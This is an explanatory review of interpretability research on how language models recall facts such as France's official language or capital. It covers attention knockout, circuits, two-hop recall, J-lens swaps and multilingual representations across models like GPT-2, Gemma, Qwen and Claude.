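After the handoff in Gemma-3-4B-it, changing the country's token no longer affects the answer. This raises the questions of what that token contains when later tokens read from it and how they use that information. In "The official language of France is", the model must combine "France" with "official language" and predict "French" at the last token, "is".

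### From the country's name to the last token

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) divides this process into three stages. The experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with factual prompts that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple).

The researchers' main tool was attention knockout. An attention head gives every earlier token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights, so setting a token's score to minus infinity makes its weight zero. The researchers used this to stop the last token from attending to the subject's name, in every head across a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J. They blocked several layers at once because the information could otherwise get through in a neighbouring layer. Then they moved the window up through the model and repeated the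 test with the other words of the prompt.

Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, in earlier layers. This order held whether the subject came before or after the relation in the text. In the sentence about France, then, "is" would first receive the information that the question concerns an official language, and only later the relevant information from "France".

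By that time, the hidden state at the subject's name contains much more than the name. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to it and measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the words included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. When they set the output of ten early feed-forward layers to zero at this token, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. So the early feed-forward layers seem to supply most of the associated facts.

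In the last stage, attention extracts one of these facts. For 68.2% of the prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token had the model's eventual answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. That answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the attention layers were not just copying that state's most prominent word. Extraction also depended on the earlier enrichment. It became up to 50% less frequent when the attention layers were given the subject's hidden state from an early layer.

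Attention heads may also store some of the knowledge. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked the subject's input vector to the answer. The link from France to French could therefore be stored partly in the feed-forward layers that add information to the representation of "France" and partly in the heads that extract the answer from it.

These percentages are averages over many kinds of fact, and some of the prompts may not test recall. Saynova and colleagues later found many probable shortcuts in what appears to be the same GPT-2 XL sample.

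### The heads that carry France and French

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, used the sentence about France's official language as their running example. They treated GPT-2 Medium as a network of attention heads and feed-forward layers, with a connection wherever the output of one enters the input of another. They set each connection to zero in turn and gave it the score

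S = log P(French, full model) − log P(French, without the connection)

If the score was below a threshold, they deleted the connection for good. What remains at the end is called a circuit.

In the circuit for France, a relation head in layer 14 attends to the words that state the relation and produces words related to language. A mover head in the same layer attends to "France" and carries information about it to the last token, where a feed-forward layer maps France to French. For most facts, the answer is present in the residual stream by the middle or late layers, and the remaining layers make it more likely.

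The circuit for country languages has 329 connections. With all other connections set to zero, it placed the right language among its top ten words for all the facts used to build it and for 75% of the held-back facts. The full model did so for only 16% of the held-back facts. Yao and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model add noise, but it is odd for part of the model to outperform the full model by so much. Setting connections to zero also changes the input to the remaining parts, so the circuit may not work the way it does inside the full model. For capitals, both the circuit and the full model scored 0% on the held-back facts, so it is impossible to tell whether that circuit generalises.

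*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traced how a model completes "The capital of France is" and found seven heads that attend to the country and promote its capital. What they promote depends mostly on the hidden state at "France", which depends on early feed-forward layers, consistent with Geva's account. Four of the seven also take part in two tasks that require copying a word from earlier in the text, so those four are not specialised in capitals.

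One of the seven heads is head 7 of layer 14, which is also the number of the mover head in Yao's language circuit. Both numberings fit GPT-2 Medium, so this is probably a single head that helps move both the capital and the language from "France". The two relations would then share a small part of their mechanism, although other heads could still treat them differently.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) that several heads each add partial evidence for the answer. In those they call relation heads, the relation's words contribute at least ten times as much to the head's effect on the answer as the subject's words do. Such a head promotes many languages whichever country the prompt names, which explains why wrong languages appear among the model's top guesses. Patching the strongest relation heads did not lower performance on average, so these heads don't seem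 to depend on the subject. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend on the subject more.

With invented numbers, the addition might look like this:

| Candidate | Heads reading "France" | Heads reading "official language" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| German | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first group of heads promotes French and Paris about equally, and the second promotes French and German about equally, so the sum of their outputs favours French. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that removing the country and removing the relation produce different kinds of wrong answers.

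The additive account differs from Geva's, in which the relation determines what the last token extracts from "France". In the additive account, the heads that attend to "France" could produce the same mixture of French and Paris whether the question is about the capital or the language. A model could use both mechanisms, and *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) describes mixture heads, which attend to the subject and the relation at once.

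### Separating the request from the content

A hidden state may affect the answer either because it already contains the fact or because it determines which fact later layers retrieve. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two roles, which they call content and routing. They used questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and edited the hidden state at the last input token.

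Content in Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a 36-layer model, was measured using two countries each from Africa, Asia and Europe, with the hidden states averaged for each continent. The differences between the three averages define a two-dimensional space, in which a hidden state can be closer to Africa or to Asia.

For the request, they compared the hidden states for two countries, such as Kenya and China. They removed the part of the difference that lay in the continent space, along with a direction for choosing between items listed in a prompt. Scaled to length 1, the rest is the request direction r. If m is the midpoint between the two hidden states, then α = r · (h − m) measures how far a state lies towards its own country. The two edits are

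deletion: h′ = h − α r
reversal: h′ = h − 2α r

Deletion moves the state to the midpoint between the two countries along r, and reversal moves it to the other country's side, equally far from the midpoint. The researchers built r from one wording of the question and tested it on two other wordings, with 24 new pairs of countries. As a control, they made eight random changes of the same length and subtracted the average effect of the most damaging one from the result.

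The request direction identified the right country in every test question at every layer, but editing it affected the answer detectably only from layer 28 onwards. The effect was largest at layer 32, where deleting the direction reduced the right continent's lead over the other in log probability by 2.4 more than the random changes did, and reversing it reduced the lead by 7.2 more. The right continent was still more probable in all 96 questions after deletion, and reversal made the other continent more probable in only 15. Copying in the other country's entire hidden state did so in all 96.

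Reversing the request direction at layer 32 also moved the content at layer 36 towards the wrong continent. This suggests that the direction can influence which fact the later layers produce. The effect of deleting the direction was uncertain, so the experiment doesn't establish that the later layers need it.

The two roles overlapped across layers. At layer 21, where the request component began a sustained rise in strength, 69.8% of the hidden states were already closer to the right continent than to the wrong one, and by layer 28 the share was 96.9%. Deleting the content began to damage the answer at layer 27, and editing the request began to do so at layer 28.

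A two-dimensional space can't capture all of a model's information about continents. After Wei and colleagues remove that space, the difference between the model's representations of Kenya and China may still include facts that later layers could use to derive the continent, so some of what they call routing could be content in another form.

The researchers also compared Qwen with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-Instruct. Each prompt listed two countries and asked for the continent of the first or the second. They used a single request direction, for first versus second, across all pairs. Deleting the content damaged the answer from layer 27 of 36 through the last layer in Qwen, from layer 14 of 28 in Llama and from layer 18 of 34 in Gemma, again through the last layer. Deleting the request direction did less damage in later layers than in earlier ones in all three models, but Llama's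 early effect was not robust when the researchers fitted the direction to different examples.

The decline also depends on how one defines the request. In Qwen, a direction built separately for each pair of countries still had a large effect in late layers, where the shared direction had no more effect than random changes. However, the pair-specific edits were about five times as large, so the difference may come from their size rather than their direction.

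A change derived from questions answered with "Africa" or "Asia" also shifted answers from "African" towards "Asian" in all three models. The change seldom worked when the prompt assigned each continent an invented code, such as "dax" for Africa. Of the code sets that the models could use reliably, it transferred to one of five in Qwen and to none in Llama or Gemma. The transfer to adjectives is only modest evidence of an abstract representation of the continent, because "Africa" and "African" are similar words.

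A test of capitals gave clearer evidence that a model can have two facts available at once. The prompt named two countries, such as France and Germany, and asked for the capital of one of them. In the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, Wei and colleagues edited the state at layer 26, changing only the component that distinguishes the first country from the second. They then continued the computation from the edited state twice, setting this component to "first" in one run and "second" in the other. In 60–77% of the questions, depending on the layer and the group of countries, the two runs gave the two matching capitals and passed the other controls. The edited state must therefore have retained what the model needed to produce both Paris and Berlin. The researchers did not run this final test on the three instruction-tuned models, because those models' earlier results had not met their criteria.

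### When the prompt contradicts memory

A prompt can also supply an answer that conflicts with the stored one, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model can recall Warsaw from its weights or copy London from the text. Yu and others found in 2023 that, on such prompts, some attention heads promote the memorised answer and others promote the one in the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the behavioural part of that work on 31 models from four families, with 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets for five other relations.

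Larger models tended to rely more on memory. The rank correlation between a model's size and its share of memorised answers was 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages. Averaged over all the models, 30% of answers about capitals and 58% of answers about languages came from memory. The share may be higher for languages because many countries' names resemble the names of their languages, so the country's name remains a clue to the true answer.

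Yu and others also found that models give the memorized answer more often for countries that people write about frequently. Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed this in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest one, Qwen3-32B. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rarely mentioned countries so firmly that frequency no longer matters.

Training after the initial stage had no consistent effect on the share of memorised answers. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

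| Models | Capitals | Official languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, post-trained | −10.0 | −31.8 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | +41.4 | +10.0 |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | −13.8 | −18.1 |

The wording mattered even more. In Qwen3-14B, the share of memorised answers differed by 95 percentage points between the question form and "Of course, the capital of Poland is", though the paper's abstract gives a lower maximum of 80 points. Irrelevant text also had large effects. Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital 29% of the time when the question followed directly, but 93% of the time after 128 tokens about plant cells. In Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same kind of text often had the opposite effect.

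These shifts make it unlikely that a fixed set of heads determines the outcome. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work by Li and others (2025) in which "memory heads" and "context heads" exchanged roles after slight changes to the degree of conflict. In every family tested, the logit lens showed the two candidate answers separating clearly only in the second half of the layers. Using linear maps in GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues found that a false statement in the prompt doesn't necessarily erase the true fact.

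### Swapping the unstated middle step

Some questions need two facts. "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands" requires a step from the tower to France and another from France to Paris. This is a poor test of whether a model takes both steps, because the tower is in Paris and the model could answer by association. The Sydney Opera House makes a better test because it is not in Australia's capital, Canberra.

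Even then, a correct answer doesn't show that the model took both steps, because it might have stored a direct link from the landmark to the capital. If it did, changing its internal representation of the unstated country should not change the answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this kind of test on 50 two-hop questions. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across the 50 questions, they used random replacements from the same category, and the answer matching the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

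These swaps took effect about 17 percent earlier than swaps of the answers' own vectors, so the model seems to use the middle step before it has computed the answer. The failures are harder to interpret because they could come from a stored shortcut or an edit that was too weak.

In another test, the researchers represented the middle step without using the J-lens. They averaged hidden states over prompts that implied the same middle step in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all middle steps. J-lens vectors accounted for only 10–15% of the variance in the resulting vectors. Over 90 questions, swapping this part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder changed it as intended in 28%. That fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-lens part at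 its original value, so most of the remainder's effect came from changing the J-lens part in later layers.

Removing J-lens vectors also hurt performance much more here than in most other tasks. Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the 50 two-hop questions correctly before the edit, and almost none after the researchers removed the most active vectors across the widest band of layers. This edit removes more than the middle step, but the result suggests that Claude has few shortcuts for answering these questions without the J-lens vectors.

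A memorised shortcut is unlikely for an arithmetic problem such as "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". For this problem, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in Opus 4.5 in the order of the calculation, and patching hidden states confirmed that the model used them at the corresponding depths.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and others (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses an internal representation of Texas to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". When they replaced it with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. Zahedi and colleagues later tested the same kind of two-step recall in Gemma-3-4B-it, using 46 questions about US cities and 51 about cities elsewhere. The model correctly answered 25 of the US questions and 30 of the others. In most of its mistakes, it gave the intermediate answer, such as Switzerland instead of its capital when asked about Zurich.

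At the city's token, the J-lens ranked the state among its top five words from about layer 7, and the country from about layer 15. The logit lens showed the state only from layer 22 and the country only from layer 24. At the last token, the state appeared before the capital in 92% of the US questions, with the state typically appearing at layer 23 and the capital at layer 27. This order would be expected if the model first finds Texas and then Austin.

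In 77% of the questions about other countries, however, the capital appeared at the last token no later than the country did. A memorised link from city to capital would produce this pattern, because the model could then reach the capital without going through the country.

The edits complicate this interpretation. The table shows how often each edit produced the capital of the new state or country.

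| Edit | US questions | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city's token | 92% | 98% |
| The same swap with logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city itself at its token | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

If the model relied on a direct link from city to capital, changing the country at the city's token should have had little effect. Instead, it worked in nearly every case, and better than changing the city. The model could still have a direct link, because the swap added four times as much of the new country as it removed of the old, and this may have overridden a link that would normally have been enough. Removing the country without adding another would be a more informative test, since a model with a direct link should still find the capital.

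At the last token, "Texas" is readable from layer 23, but replacing it with "California" almost never made the model answer "Sacramento". On the Dallas question, the model answered "California" instead. So at this token, the state acts more like a candidate answer than a step towards the capital.

Copying whole hidden states from a question about Oakland gave a consistent result. Copying the hidden state at the city's token changed the answer up to layer 24, and copying the one at the last token changed it from layer 25. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city's token. If that is right, the order in which words appear at the last token is weak evidence for either one step or two, because the country and its capital could arrive there together even if the model had worked out the country first, several layers earlier and at another token.

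*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the Dallas question in a Gemma model and describes a similar route. A feed-forward layer adds a feature at "is" that makes an attention head attend to geographic associations at "Dallas". The head then moves "Austin" to the last token, and later layers strengthen that answer. Mover heads get a capital from the name of its country in a similar way, but here the head gets it from the name of a city. Once the city's token carries information about its state, the second step may therefore look much like one-step recall.

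### Answers that appear before the written reasoning

A chat model can also write out the middle step, and the answer may form during the writing or before it starts. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House and told it to think step by step. The J-lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 25, before the model had written "Australia".

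They then tested the model on 100 questions that ask for a fact, such as the capital or currency, about the country where a celebrity was born. It answered 44 correctly. In 43% of those cases, the J-lens ranked the right answer first somewhere in the prompt before the written reasoning began. For questions that needed only one fact, the figure was 92%. A plausible wrong answer came first in at most 5% of cases for either kind of question.

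Gemma's hidden states often contain the answer to a two-step question before the model writes the first step, but less often than for a one-step question. The researchers did not edit these hidden states, and the model may still derive its final answer from what it has written.

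## French as a fact and French as the language of the text

A model can complete the English sentence "most people in France speak" with "French", continue a French novel in French without being told the language, and answer "French" when asked which language the novel is in. The first task involves recalling a fact about France, the second producing French text, and the third identifying the language of a text. A model could use one representation of French for all three or separate ones.

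### Swapping Spanish for French

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses eight passages to test whether the label for a text also controls the language the model writes. In the published example, the passage is in Spanish. The researchers swapped the J-lens vectors of "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question about the passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
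|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the first four kinds of answer changed on nearly every trial.

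The last task is a demanding test because the inserted sentence was in French, so after the swap it matched the label at the question. A model that compared the two should have missed the change of language.

To get from a Spanish passage to the peseta, the model needs something like a step from the language to Spain. After the label was swapped, the model answered the same currency question with the franc. The label for a text can therefore affect which country's facts the model recalls, even when it doesn't affect the language the model writes.

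However, the swap changed only the hidden states at the question. Those at the passage's words stayed the same, and attention heads could still read the language from them. The model may even have detected the French sentence before it reached the question. These tasks evidently don't depend on the label at the question, but they might still depend on a label at the passage's tokens.

A model may also need the label when it can't just continue in the language of the text, as in translation. With its most active J-lens vectors removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated much worse than an unedited Haiku 4.5. But this edit also removes vectors for what a sentence is about, so losing the label may not be what made the translations worse.

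### The same edit in smaller models

*JLence* tried the Spanish-to-French edit on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b. The edit changed the language the models named from Spanish to French, as it did in Claude, but unlike in Claude, it also made them continue the passage in French. Gemma's French was fluent, and a score for agreement, apparently with the unedited text, fell from 100% to 24%. *JLence* suggests the results differ because these models are far smaller than Claude and because the project didn't use Anthropic's method for breaking a hidden state down into a few J-lens vectors.

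There is some evidence that larger models handle the language of an answer more separately from its content. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied models with two, four and eight billion weights that answer questions about images. The models had to name a coloured shape in the language of the question. The researchers took the outputs of 16 attention heads from a run with a different language and image, and inserted them into the current run. The four-billion model named the original shape in the other run's language in 93.0% of the edited runs, and the eight-billion model did so in 95.3%. The two-billion model did so in only 23.7%, and copied the other run's word in 55.7%.

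These results don't suggest a single size at which the separation appears, since these image models managed it with four billion weights and *JLence*'s edit failed at nine billion. The two experiments also differ in what they separate, with one separating a concept from the language that expresses it and the other the name of a language from its use. Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to review its paper, and he repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. His *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) doesn't list the passage test among them, though that test would have helped fill the gap between Gemma-2-9b and Claude.

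The missing decomposition is unlikely to explain the difference, because Anthropic's swap exchanges the amounts of just two vectors and doesn't need the decomposition. The strength of the edit is a more likely explanation. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page warns that swaps in smaller models easily become too strong, and says they had to be applied at fewer layers to get the desired result. *JLence*'s instructions for the Gemma test specify swapping at 16 of the model's 42 layers. The right layers can also depend on the task. In Gemma-3-4B-it, Zahedi and colleagues swapped "undue" for "rural" in a question about antonyms, and the model answered "urban" only when they edited layers 18 to 20.

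*JLence*'s summary doesn't specify which tokens the language edit covered. If it covered the passage or the newly written text, it changed hidden states that Anthropic did not change. Editing only the question, at several strengths, would help show whether the method or the model is responsible.

### Features that belong to one language

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for features tied to the language of a text. They used Llama 3.2 1B and sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of its feed-forward layers, which gave them about two million features. They ran the model on text in 15 languages and measured the share p of each language's tokens on which a feature was active. They then divided these shares by their total, so that they added up to 1, and calculated the entropy of the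 result q:

H = −Σ q ln q

Low entropy means the feature is active mostly in one language. Suppose there are three languages, and a feature is active on 60% of French tokens, 3% of Spanish tokens and 3% of German tokens. Its entropy is 0.37. A feature that is equally active in all three has the highest possible entropy, ln 3, or about 1.10.

To count as specific to French, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of French tokens and in at least 98% of the French text samples, and its activation rate in every other language had to be less than half its rate in French. Across all the languages, 540 features met the equivalent conditions. Most were in the middle and late layers, whereas features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

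When Andrylie and colleagues then suppressed all of a language's features at once, the model became worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on the others. English was an exception, possibly because it dominates the training data and its features are more specialised. Amplifying a language's features hardly affected prediction in that language but could badly disrupt it in others.

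Amplification could also change the language of new text. With the French features amplified and no prompt, the model began a sentence in English and switched to French partway through. When it wrote code with another language's features amplified, it sometimes kept the programming syntax in English and put only comments or quoted text in the other language. Stronger amplification produced the chosen language more often, but also more incoherent text.

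These features aren't entirely separate from facts about countries. The researchers describe one Thai feature as recognising the word "Thailand", one Portuguese feature as recognising "Brazil" and one Hindi feature as recognising "Pakistan". But a feature qualified only if it was active in nearly every sample of its language, so each of these probably responds to much more than a country's name.

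The researchers didn't ask the edited model about France. If it still answered "French" with its French features suppressed, that result would complement the passage experiment, in which Claude kept writing Spanish after its label for the text had changed.

### Asking for the capital in another language

If a model uses one representation of France in every language, it should be able to answer a question about France in Japanese if it can answer the same question in English. Liu and colleagues asked their nine models, in five languages, for capitals and official languages, using facts from KLAR, a multilingual collection of factual questions. The table shows accuracy on direct questions for the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models they tested.

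| Language of the question | Capitals, 1B | Capitals, 12B | Official languages, 1B | Official languages, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.5% | 92.6% | 65.3% | 66.3% |
| Arabic | 45.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| Japanese | 27.4% | 74.1% | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| Korean | 36.6% | 75.3% | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Chinese | 34.5% | 64.9% | 39.5% | 60.5% |

Across all nine models, accuracy on capitals averaged about 90% in English and between 51% and 56% in the other languages. So a model that correctly names a capital in English often fails to name it in Japanese, though larger models fail less often.

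For official languages, the 12B model nearly closes the gap. But scores in English only range from 65% to 68% across the nine models, regardless of size, which suggests that the test limits them. The test contains 602 facts about official languages, about three times as many as there are countries. If some places appear once for each official language, a model that always gives the same answer for a place can't get all of that place's questions right.

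The mix of languages in training probably matters too. Qwen-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 50.7% of the questions about official languages correctly in Chinese but only 15.8% in Japanese. Guessing the language from the country's name should have been easy in Japanese, where the word for French is the word for France with one character added.

These scores don't show whether a model lacked the fact or only failed to produce the expected word. An answer counted as correct only if it began with that word, so "Paris" in Latin letters would be marked wrong after a question in Japanese.

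*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), which uses France and Paris as its example, compares KLAR answers across 17 languages. For each pair of languages, it calculates

consistency = facts correct in both / facts correct in at least one

This measure depends on accuracy as well as agreement. Suppose a model gets 90 facts right in English and 50 in Japanese, and all 50 are among the 90. Its consistency is only 0.56. A low value therefore doesn't show that the model stores separate facts for each language.

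### English words in the middle layers

Wendler and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama 2 models often passed through English when neither the prompt nor the answer was in English. When a model translated a French word into Chinese, for example, the logit lens could show the English word in the middle layers and the Chinese word only near the end. Other work from that year proposed a similar sequence, in which early layers convert the text into a language-independent form, middle layers work on that form, and late layers convert the result into the language of the answer.

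*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds an experiment in which researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, along with the word "Chinese". When the researchers swapped the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", Claude still answered in Chinese, but its answer changed from the word for "big" to the word for "long".

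Nanda replicated the multilingual results on Qwen 3.6 27B but is less sure that they show a preference for English. The vectors for "big" and its Chinese equivalent may be similar, apart from a component for the language. If the English vectors are also slightly longer, they will get higher scores from the same hidden state and displace the Chinese words at the top of the list. Similar vectors would also complicate the swap, because changing the English word's component would partly change the Chinese word's.

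The language that appears also seems to depend on the model. In *The Model's Inner Stage*, Goltsev (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B in English for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The J-lens showed the Chinese word for Paris at the tower's tokens from layer 8 onwards. He also reports that "France" appeared when he asked the question in Russian, and that the concepts showed up in English and Chinese. This is some evidence that a question in one language can activate a representation of France shared across languages, but in that test he only read the hidden states and did not change them. Replacing the representation of France with that of China while the model processes the Russian question, then checking whether it answers with Beijing's Russian name, would test whether the model uses what the lens shows.

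### Answers that fail during translation

If middle layers often contain the answer in English, a model could recall the right capital and still fail to write it in the language of the question. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) traced wrong answers through the layers and found that the correct answer in English often ranked first in the middle-to-upper layers. In the final layers, as the model switched to the target language, a wrong answer in that language overtook the correct one.

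Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, attribute 21.7% of errors to translation failures, in which the model seemed to have the answer in English but gave a wrong one in the target language. The remaining errors, more than three-quarters of the total, have other causes, including facts that the model never retrieved.

When asked to translate the expected answers directly, the model scored 56.1%, compared with 21.3% on recall. This comparison overstates how much accuracy the model loses in translation, because the translation prompt supplies the correct English word even for facts the model can't recall. The hidden states give better evidence. At layers 21 to 25, the last token's state contained the same English answer in both tasks, but the later states moved towards the more accurate word in the target language only in the translation task. The model therefore has some ability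 to translate that it doesn't fully use during recall.

Paris is an awkward example because its name is spelled the same in English, French, German and Portuguese. A model that skips the translation step still gets the answer right in all four. London is a better test, since it becomes "Londres" in French and Spanish.

Training a model to recall facts in several languages doesn't necessarily stop it from answering in the wrong language. *PolyFact* (2026) used reinforcement learning on OLMo 2, an open model whose most common errors were incoherent answers, such as random numbers or mixtures of languages. The training reduced other kinds of failure, which differed between Latin-alphabet languages and others. But for proper nouns, it made the model more likely to answer in the wrong language.

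Overlap between the fact and the target language may contribute to these errors. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) measured how much the directions for a topic's facts in English overlapped with the directions for the target language. In each of ten languages, including French, topics with more overlap tended to have lower accuracy. The link was strongest for Japanese, Russian and Korean. This is a correlation between whole groups of facts, so it can't show that French as an output language interferes with French as an answer about France.

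Making a model forget facts is another way to test whether its languages share storage. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), training a model to forget facts in one language often made it partly forget them in others. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) separated the relevant weight changes into a part shared across languages and smaller parts specific to each. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in all the languages, while removing one language's part mainly affected that language. Neither result is specific to countries, but both suggest that a model can share much of a fact across languages and still need some separate mechanisms to use it in each.
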